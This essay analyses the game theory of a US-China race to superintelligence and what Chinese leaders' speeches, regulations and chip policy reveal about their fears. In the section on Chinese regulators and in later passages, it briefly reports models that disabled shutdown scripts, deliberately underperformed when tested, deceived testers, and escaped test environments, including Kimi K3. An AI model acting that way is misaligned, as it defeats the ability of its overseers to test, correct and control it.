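Here s is the chance that a side keeps control if it races and wins, set at 0.85. P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) is the leading side's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost from racing.

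With a gap of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.2, P is 73%, which leaves the trailing side with a 27% chance of winning. That chance rises to 44% if it races while the other side pauses, and falls to 15% if it pauses while the other side races. If the winner also takes all (W = 1), the trailing side will pause in return only if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.57 times the value of winning, and will pause alone only if the harm exceeds about 3.63 times that value.

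If the side behind pauses alone, it nearly halves its own chance of winning but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 13%, because the side ahead will probably win anyway. The side ahead can lower the risk to below 7% by pausing alone, and it still wins more often than not. It will pause alone once a catastrophe would be more than about 0.70 times as bad as winning would be good.

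Between 0.70 and 1.57, the side ahead pauses and the side behind races. If the United States were ahead, it would pause and China would race, as American opponents of a moratorium predict. China would race because it is behind, since both states in the model consider catastrophe equally bad.

The trust game arises only when the two sides have similar capabilities. If their capabilities are equal, it arises when a catastrophe would be about 0.76 to 2.16 times as bad as winning would be good. It disappears once the capability gap exceeds about 0.12. In a more unequal race, the side ahead does not need to trust the side behind in order to pause.

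Less uncertainty makes the side behind harder to restrain, because extra speed makes more difference when luck matters less. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, that side will match a rival's pause only above a threshold of about 3.56, since racing while the rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

### Reassurance about coming second

Suppose the loser would keep some of what it values, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1. With the original uncertainty of 0.2, the side behind will pause in return once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 0.80 times the value of winning, roughly half the earlier figure. The threshold falls because coming second is less frightening, even though AI is no more dangerous than before.

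Compared with a safe win, a catastrophe is a loss of 1 + K and coming second is a loss of W. In both cases, the side behind pauses in return when the loss from catastrophe is at least about 2.57 times the loss from coming second. Washington could therefore move Beijing towards restraint by convincing it either that AI is more dangerous or that an American lead would be less harmful. American officials who promise global dominance push Beijing away from restraint, even if everything they say about AI safety is true.

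A state's promises about what it will do after winning are weak reassurance, because once it has won, it no longer needs to keep them. Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to offer China non-interference after securing its lead has this problem. A Chinese government would have more reason to trust protections it controlled itself. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, they already limit how much China could lose by coming second.

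Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is useful because a state that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to race. Threats of preventive war aim to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but they give the rival more evidence that coming second would be dangerous.

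### What the moratorium model leaves out

The states in the model decide once and cannot respond to what they see. Roussel and colleagues suggest that in a longer game a state might pause for a while, then start racing once it valued getting ahead more than further safety work.

The model also assigns both states the same loss from a catastrophe, so it cannot represent a China that fears catastrophe more than America does, or the reverse. Much of the debate over Chinese concern is about that difference.

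A more serious problem is that when both states pause in the model, one of them still reaches superintelligence safely and collects the winner's payoff, so the pause is more like a careful race than a moratorium. The side ahead gives up little by pausing, because it still expects to win 73% of the time. Nobody would win in a real moratorium, so the model probably overestimates how readily the side ahead would stop. It may underestimate how readily the side behind would stop, since that side would give up a 27% chance of winning but escape a 73% chance of losing.

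The authors think the perceived danger is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters by AI researchers, polls of Americans, an executive order by President Biden and the safety institutes that several governments founded. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it is a poor guide to how bad Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be.

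### RAND's models of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine whether the prisoner's dilemma describes the race to AGI. They assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than half.

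If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the danger this creates. Acceleration by both costs no more than acceleration by one.

The result depends on whether c is larger than (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. This gain is the extra chance of being first multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what the paper calls a coordination game, which has the form of a trust game.

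Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of being first. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. These are one country's payoffs, so a higher number is better:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, c = 1 | 6 | 3 |
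| Accelerate, c = 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline, c = 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Accelerate, c = 4 | 4 | 2 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better whether or not the rival does. When c is 4, it is better only if the rival accelerates (the right-hand column). In this model, no amount of fear makes a country hold back while its rival accelerates. Even if c were 1,000, the country would bear c in full either way, and accelerating would improve its chance of being first.

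Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, each with a fixed chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. A country might then hold back because it expects that if it raced, its rival would retaliate by accelerating permanently. That threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

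Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, reached gloomier results. Root also began with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes made the competition worse. Repetition can help in one RAND model and hurts in the other, so repeated dealings alone are not enough to make the two governments cooperate. But when Root added risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation became possible.

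### The argument that the race is a trust game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care above all about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back, provided the other does.

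The first danger is preventive war, which Katzke and Futerman think a racing state could avoid in only three cases. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case the state had no need to race. The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely because of the huge data centres it would need. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

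The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be very dangerous if its makers could not control it. Katzke and Futerman also think that only very rapid progress would produce a decisive advantage, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up. Such rapid progress would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.

The third danger is that whoever controlled the system could use it to take power at home. Katzke and Futerman are mainly concerned about American democracy. A one-party state has no liberal democracy to lose, but its leaders might still worry that the people running the project would gain more power than them.

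Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game by giving each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their table has the last two figures swapped, which would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival, contrary to their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the 11% depends on their illustrative payoffs. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%.

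They accept that a state might knowingly risk human extinction. In one example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will. A Chinese project would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, and the United States considers these equally bad, so it builds. This is the two-fears argument with the countries swapped. If the United States came to put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, it would do better not to build.

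### How the danger is related to the prize

RAND's prisoner's dilemma and Katzke and Futerman's trust game rest on different assumptions, mainly about whether the danger of racing grows with the reward for winning. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, which they list as a limitation. A huge reward can then come with a modest danger, and that combination produces a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the features that would make superintelligence worth winning would also make it hard to survive.

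Katzke and Futerman's reasoning is persuasive for the most extreme forecasts, because it is difficult to believe both that a system could defeat China's armed forces and that its makers could easily switch it off. It is less persuasive for the ordinary advantages that governments also compete for, such as better weapons and a richer economy. AI could make a country considerably stronger without threatening anyone's survival if it went wrong. Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence. A Chinese government that wanted AI mainly for those ordinary advantages might still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

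Even for superintelligence, greater danger does not necessarily produce a trust game. If any race in the worked example, by one side or both, also brought a 10% chance of a war as bad for China as domination, China would hold back in return once a catastrophe was 2 times as bad as domination, instead of 3. The threshold for holding back alone would stay at about 13, because China could not reduce the risk of war by holding back while the United States raced. The danger of war therefore makes agreements more attractive without making a state more willing to hold back first.

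States that care only about survival might consider catastrophe and domination equally bad, as in Katzke and Futerman's own example. The 10% chance of war would then not be enough to make China hold back. It would need to be over 20%, because the worked example leaves China with a 40% chance of being dominated even if both countries hold back. If mutual restraint removed that threat entirely, even a slight fear of AI would make China hold back in return, since racing would bring new dangers and no extra protection. China's choice therefore depends largely on whether an AI agreement would also make it feel safe from the United States.

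### What winning alone would be worth

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, assumes that mutual restraint removes the threat. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get a payoff of zero. If only one side builds it, that side either keeps control and gains something from the other, or loses control and everyone suffers.

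When the rival has stopped, the choice is between stopping too, for a payoff of zero, and racing, which could end in winning or in catastrophe. Racing is not worth the risk if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ (1 + n), where n is how many times worse a catastrophe is than winning is good. That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

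The essay replies to Hunter Ash, a commentator who thinks the United States cannot leave the race. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but Ash writes of AGI that "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A side that stopped could not retaliate if the other secretly built AGI and kept control of it. Ash concludes that stopping makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

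The essay's rule does not depend on how bad losing would be. A state whose rival has stopped cannot lose the race, so it only has to decide whether winning is worth the risk. Ash's fear of a secret project is still relevant, because the worse losing would be, the surer a state must be that its rival has really stopped. This is a reason to improve verification, but it does not turn the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

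A security seeker gains little by beating a rival that has stopped racing, so even a small risk of catastrophe should hold it back, while a dominance seeker may accept that risk. Personal motives could also lead a leader to accept it. One reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that although people in AI say they are racing and behave as if they were, it does not follow that going fast is good for them. She calls it "not clearly good, even selfishly". Two governments could both race because each wrongly assumed it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

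### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, considers two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. He finds that they face a prisoner's dilemma if their risks add up, and a stag hunt if they do not. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

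When risks add up, a party that starts racing creates the same amount of new danger whatever the other does. Its decision hardly depends on the other's, so trust makes little difference. When the risks do not add up, the first party to start creates all the danger and the second adds none, so it makes sense for each to hold back only as long as the other does.

The worked example lies between these cases. China adds 10 points of risk by racing alone and 3 points by joining an American race. Changing only the risk when both race gives the following results:

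| Chance of catastrophe if both race | China holds back in return if C is above | China holds back alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, no more than if one races | 3D | no level of C |
| 15%, as in the worked example | 3D | about 13D |
| 22%, the two risks add up | 3D | 4D |

Abraham and colleagues make the assumption in the top row, so fear never leads one side to stop alone in their model. In the bottom row, a frightened China would be much more willing to stop alone, because its own programme would create much of the danger.

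A Chinese leadership that fears catastrophe has reasons both to race and to hold back. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to destroy both countries, and the United States is likely to build one, a Chinese project adds little to the danger. But two projects also mean two chances of an accident, and each country may take more risks because the other is close behind. Warning China that American laboratories are about to cause a catastrophe gives it a reason to want an agreement, but also makes its own restraint look pointless if no agreement is available.

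### Believing that one's own side is safer

So far both countries' systems have been equally dangerous, but governments may not see it that way. Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of an American lead on safety assumes that an American project would be more careful than a Chinese one. Chinese planners could assume the opposite.

Suppose Chinese leaders think a Chinese system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, even in a race. They put the risk from an American system at 12% if the United States races alone and 15% if it has to hurry because China is racing too. If both race and each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is the average of 5% and 15%, or 10%. This is lower than the 12% risk if China stays out.

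If America races, China now races too, however much it fears a catastrophe. In the original example, enough fear would have made China stop even if America continued. Here, more fear makes racing more attractive, because racing appears to reduce the risk of catastrophe as well as the risk of domination. Mutual restraint is also harder to reach. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when China races alone and 2% when neither country races, China matches American restraint only if it considers a catastrophe more than 10 times as bad as domination, rather than 3 times.

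The reasoning works only if the Chinese project is much safer than the American one, because China's entry also makes the American project more dangerous. With these numbers, if the risk from an American system was 15%, the risk from a Chinese one would have to be below 9%. If the Chinese system were only 4 or 5 points safer, China would still increase the total danger by joining the race.

The planners would also need to know how safe each side's systems would be during a race. A laboratory that is careful when it has plenty of time may cut corners when a rival is a few weeks behind. Katzke and Futerman expect racing states to move people and money from control research to capabilities research. If they do, a good safety record from calmer years would be a poor guide to how safe their systems would be in a race.

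It is also unclear whether anyone can estimate such risks to within a few points. Conitzer says that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly foresaw them. In October 2026 he joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Its members proposed conditions ranging from better computer security to ensuring that AI did not send probes across the universe. He concluded that they had quite different outcomes in mind. If specialists cannot agree on what might happen, a government has little basis for saying its own programme is 6 points safer than its rival's.

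If two rival governments each believe their own side is the safer one, both will race in the name of safety, even though they can't both be right. A government confident in its methods of control could offer them to its rival. This would lower the risk from the rival's systems without adding a second racer, although some methods might also help the rival build faster.

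## What China's leaders say and do about both fears

Whether China is a conditional racer depends on how its leaders weigh an AI catastrophe against American domination, and outsiders have to infer that from speeches, rules and spending. Xi's speeches and the official accounts of Politburo meetings carry the most authority, because officials and companies take their direction from them. Regulators turn that direction into advice or binding rules. Warnings from Chinese scientists are not binding unless a regulator adopts them.

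### Xi and the Politburo on losing control of AI

The Politburo, the Communist Party's group of top officials, holds a study session roughly every six weeks, at which an outside expert lectures and Xi speaks. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI, for the first time since 2018. According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunity. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. But most of the account is about development, and Xi also described what China had to do to "win superiority in the field of AI".

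Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the AI safety group Concordia AI commented on the session in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' views published at Stanford. They noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented. But Xi did not name a specific technology or describe an accident. Chinese AI regulations at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, so he may have had those in mind. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out in the same collection that the account did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even the large language models behind chatbots. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, worked on computer vision and pattern recognition, far from the fastest-moving research of the time.

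Xi became more specific in 2026. On 8 July he told a meeting of Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted this as a shift in tone from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it was going wrong. Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version of that speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?", said he wanted AI to be "always under human control", and called for constantly improved measures to "forestall loss of control". He repeated the phrase about human control at the White House on 24 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

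Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that she believes the Shanghai speech was the first time Xi had spoken specifically about losing control of AI. In January he had raised loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. But she warns that "controllable", a word used in Chinese AI policy for years, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She is not sure that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal had treated human control much more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

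Her doubt was reasonable in July but is harder to maintain after November, when a *Qiushi* article warned of AI that developed goals at odds with human expectations, a description of misalignment. Xi did not write the article, and his own remarks still fit several ideas of what control means.

Some Chinese experts have been more explicit than the leadership. Wagner and Zhou observed in 2025 that standards bodies and national security specialists increasingly mentioned threats to human existence. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, commenting on the same Politburo session, judged that people who worried about AI safety were still a minority in Chinese technology policy but gaining influence.

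### Regulators' frameworks and binding rules

Chinese regulators described loss of control before Xi did. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body guided by China's internet regulator, has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the passages on loss of control in the first two. In September 2024 the committee said it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In September 2025 it added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a principle. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats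 to human survival.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is less hypothetical than the earlier ones. The committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real systems.

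This document helps explain a phrase in Xi's Shanghai speech that had puzzled specialists. Xi asked people to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", and Arcesati thought "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models. The committee uses the same two terms, listing models that deceive their testers under inherent risks and escape from human control under secondary risks. It also says it is seeking answers to four "questions of the times", apparently the four Xi asked about AI in Shanghai. The drafters seem to have taken his speech as guidance, and they interpret the risks he mentioned as including AI that disobeys people.

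None of this limits what a company may build. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared the framework with research institutes and companies. The framework consists of recommendations. On catastrophic risks, the committee proposes only to study norms that people could agree on.

Rules with more force cover a narrower danger. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour and to recover from it, and users are to keep the final say. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. An example would be an agent that deletes the wrong files but that its owner can still switch off. These guidelines are about everyday failures,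 though the same agencies' powers could one day apply to a system that nobody could switch off.

According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a later version of the Reuters report, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world. A Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. In July 2026, though, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Chinese policy concentrated on applications and made only modest demands of foundation models. These are the large general models on which applications run, and serious loss of control would come from them.

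Officials have noticed that danger too. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. China has its own reason to worry, because in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

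### Confidence that the state can manage the danger

Reuters says the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is "powerful but governable". This view helps explain two statements by Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that seem to conflict. On 14 September he accused Americans of fear-mongering about AI. The next day, Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports, he urged governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but that good regulation can contain it, could say both.

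The first premise of the two-fears argument, that China's leaders believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, is therefore true with a qualification. They say loss of control is possible but also appear to believe the state can prevent it without slowing development.

That belief could keep China racing even if its leaders feared catastrophe. In the worked example, China would match American restraint if it considered catastrophe more than 3 times as bad as domination. If Chinese planners believed that their safeguards cut the added risk of racing alone from 10 percentage points to 1, China would match that restraint only if it considered catastrophe more than 30 times as bad. Confidence in safeguards therefore affects behaviour in much the same way as indifference to catastrophe. Evidence that safeguards fail, such as the escape of Kimi K3, might change Chinese policy more than another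 warning about extinction would.

### Chinese statements about American power

Chinese leaders rarely accuse the United States by name when they discuss AI. In Shanghai, Xi asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) interpreted this as a renewed objection to American limits on sharing technology.

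TC260 makes the complaint more bluntly in its safety framework. Among the inherent risks of AI, it lists certain countries' use of technological monopoly and export controls to obstruct others' development. It accuses them of maliciously cutting the global supply chain, so that users could lose access to chips, software and services. The same chapter covers models that deceive their testers. The drafters treat protecting China from American pressure and protecting people from AI as parts of one task. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, because it means "security", which includes the supply of chips, as well as "safety".

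On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about American AI itself, warning that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger the computer systems on which China's essential services depend. His ministry handles counter-espionage, so it has a professional interest in such threats. Still, his warning comes closer to the evidence needed for the two-fears argument than the complaints about chips do.

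The argument holds only if Chinese leaders believe that an American lead threatens China. In most official statements, they complain instead that the United States is keeping China from developing. Leaders can resent being cut off from chips because it will make their country poorer, without expecting anyone to rule it.

Commenting on the April 2025 Politburo session, the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that the Chinese leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He also thought it increasingly sensed that the United States wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China. Yet in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review from around the same time, he wrote that officials in Beijing knew of the American talk about decisive advantage but had probably not thought through what it implied. If both judgements are right, Chinese leaders in 2025 were alarmed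 about American intentions but had no definite idea what an American superintelligence would do to them. Triolo opposes the export controls, and in both pieces he was inferring the leadership's thinking rather than reporting it.

### American chip controls and China's response

Triolo's essay traces how the controls expanded. The October 2022 package brought in Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the equipment for producing advanced chips. One later package changed the performance thresholds above which the controls applied, and another extended the American blacklist across the whole Chinese semiconductor supply chain. In April 2025 the United States banned Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The H20 was useful for inference, which means running a model after training, so the ban threatened China's ability to use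 AI as well as develop it.

The Biden administration also wrote the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have governed where in the world companies could put advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 and planned a replacement.

By May 2025, China had retaliated against American industry with export bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which factories need to make electric cars and many other products. Triolo expected the costs to grow because Western countries would have to build new supply chains for these materials.

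China also tried to reduce the effect of the controls. At the Politburo session in the month of the H20 ban, Xi told officials to focus on mastering "high-end microchips and foundational software" and to build a computing system that China could control on its own. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has been working to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China. In July 2026 it exhibited a large AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the Shanghai conference, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). The company DeepSeek had shown in late 2024 and early 2025 that Chinese developers could build advanced models despite the controls. Triolo adds that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, now more or less concedes that the restrictions sped up China's technological progress.

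The spiral model predicts this sequence for a frightened state. Triolo calls Xi's instructions on chips a direct response to American policy. But Toner found the message of the same session strikingly consistent with what the Party had said about AI before, so the controls may have made self-reliance more urgent without being the reason Beijing wanted it.

Washington relaxed some restrictions by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States was not racing consistently either. The change also partly tested whether American controls were the only reason for China's chip programme. If they were, easier access should have weakened the programme, but TechRadar describes a renewed focus on domestic chips and AI. This does not settle the matter, because a prudent buyer would expect Washington to change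 its mind again. It did so in November 2026, when the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese use of chips abroad.

### Evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

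Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI that Beijing believes it can win the competition by getting AI into wide use, even if it isn't first to AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, she notes, the government reformed markets and scientific institutions and made computing power and data easier to obtain, rather than paying a few chosen companies to build AGI.

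Xi's speech in Shanghai had the same emphasis. He called AI an engine of economic growth and talked about factories, household devices and upgrading traditional industries. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference, found many of the thousands of visitors looking at humanoid robots. TechRadar reports that Xi has warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI and told them to use it in their existing industries. He might worry less about waste if he expected superintelligence to decide China's fate.

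Open-weight models are further evidence about both fears. Several leading Chinese companies publish the parameters of their models, which anyone can download and modify. In Shanghai, Xi reaffirmed his support for open source. A state that believed a small lead would be decisive would have good reason to keep its best models secret, and a state terrified of losing control would hesitate to release something nobody could recall. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China suggests a more ordinary motive, that cheap and open Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while comparable American models are closed.

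### Evidence that it may be racing, or may start

But Xi told the Politburo that China should win superiority in AI. China's five-year plan to 2030 gives priority to AI, and the government plans and promotes computing infrastructure. Alibaba has announced its roadmap to superintelligence. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought policymakers tacitly favoured AGI, as long as it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms. She rejected the idea that the Party would block AGI because it feared an uncontrollable machine.

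Alibaba's plans are weak evidence about the government. Triolo counted around a dozen major AI developers in each country, and a company with that many domestic competitors would want to move fast even without American rivals. State support for computing power is ambiguous because a data centre built to run hospital software can also train a more powerful model. Beijing could invest with hospitals in mind and later use the same equipment to race.

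For the same reason, the emphasis on practical uses is only partly reassuring. A company trying to sell better agents to factories might build a system that its engineers could not control, which would be just as dangerous even if the government had never decided to race for superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues rely partly on the absence of public signs that China is racing, but a government racing in secret would try to hide them. Such signs may be starting to appear. In July 2026, Arcesati mentioned media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. She could not tell whether Beijing was worried about safety or about losing valuable knowledge. If the restrictions were meant to protect knowledge, they would be an early form of the technology controls that Rendall and colleagues had not found.

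A more telling sign would be a change in who gets computing power. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, approves AI data centres and tracks the country's computing capacity. Triolo describes a scenario in which the commission decides that everything depends on one or two companies and directs advanced chips to them. So far its policy has been to spread computing power widely. A wish to put AI into every industry would not easily explain a reversal.

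### The gap between Chinese and American models

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China had to "face disparities head-on", an admission that it was behind. The following month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called DeepSeek's abilities over-hyped and said it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic supports chip controls, so his estimate also supported the company's case for keeping them.

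By July 2026 Lu was describing Chinese models as "approaching the frontier". The release of Kimi K3 during the Shanghai conference caused an uproar among American policymakers, and NPR reported that some analysts had stopped thinking of China as merely catching up. These are judgements about the direction of change, and they cannot be converted into a lead in months, which Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

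In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, a side that is far behind tends to race, and a trust game arises only when the two sides have similar capabilities. If the model is roughly right, China should become easier to restrain as it catches up.

Lu gives an independent reason to expect the same thing. She writes that Chinese officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant, low-priority problem when Chinese models lagged, and began to discuss it seriously as the models improved. One explanation is that a dangerous model in Shanghai worries them more than one in California. Lu also raises the possibility that a country claiming leadership in AI has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. If the first explanation is right, keeping China far behind would also delay its leaders in taking loss of control seriously.

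### Motives other than fear

Even if China is moving as fast as it can, it may be doing so for reasons other than fear of the United States, the simplest of which is economic growth. Xi said in Shanghai that the core industries of China's smart economy were worth at least a trillion yuan. Kevin Neville, another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks Chinese investment in AI is part of a worldwide response to economic uncertainty.

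Prestige may also matter. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interpreted Xi's presence at the conference as a sign that AI had become a pillar of his geopolitical strategy. There, Xi celebrated the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system. Schaefer describes the organisation as a bet that developing countries unable to afford the best American models will want a Shanghai-based alternative. China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success. She considers this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is gaining ground.

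The Party also wants to stay in power. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on governing the internet, which Xinhua described in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). The Georgetown researchers who published the English translation concluded that Xi saw AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control online. An official who had never considered whether an AI system might resist being switched off could count it as under "human control" because it censors reliably.

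Official phrases rarely separate these motives. Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026) reports that Xi spoke in January 2026 of "gaining a competitive edge" and "seizing initiative". A finance minister, a general and a company director could all support those goals for different reasons. China's actions in particular circumstances would be better evidence of its motives.

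| Possible cause of China's speed | What would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Fear of American dominance | Beijing gives one or two laboratories most of the advanced chips after an American breakthrough, and relaxes after a verified American halt. |
| Economic growth | Money goes wherever AI raises output, and the pace hardly changes when American laboratories speed up or stop. |
| Prestige | Beijing pays for launches and international bodies that bring recognition but little profit or safety. |
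| Commercial rivalry | Companies hurry as much after a Chinese competitor's release as after an American one. |
| Party control | Beijing holds back profitable models that it cannot censor, while hurrying tools for surveillance. |

On present evidence, the desire for economic growth explains more of what China does than any other motive. It accounts for the emphasis on industry and the impatience with wasteful projects, and it is at least consistent with giving models away. Fear of American pressure better explains the chip programme, because a country interested only in growth would buy Nvidia's chips whenever it could. But this is mainly a fear of being cut off, which would not by itself make anyone neglect safety.

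These causes also affect which agreements China might accept. If Beijing mainly wants richer industries, it would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped, as the indifference argument predicts, which would make a general slowdown harder to achieve. But it might accept a ban limited to the most dangerous systems, such as superintelligence, without much reluctance, because factories can become more productive without them. If Beijing instead fears domination, superintelligence would be the hardest thing for it to give up, because a rival that cheated could use it against China.

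### Why speeches reveal little about which fear is greater

Chinese leaders have expressed both fears, but that is easy to do and doesn't show which one matters more to them. Official documents seem to avoid ranking them. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and in the same sentence makes preventing risks the starting point and ultimate aim of its work. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". Neither sentence settles whether an official should accept a six-month delay to get a safer model.

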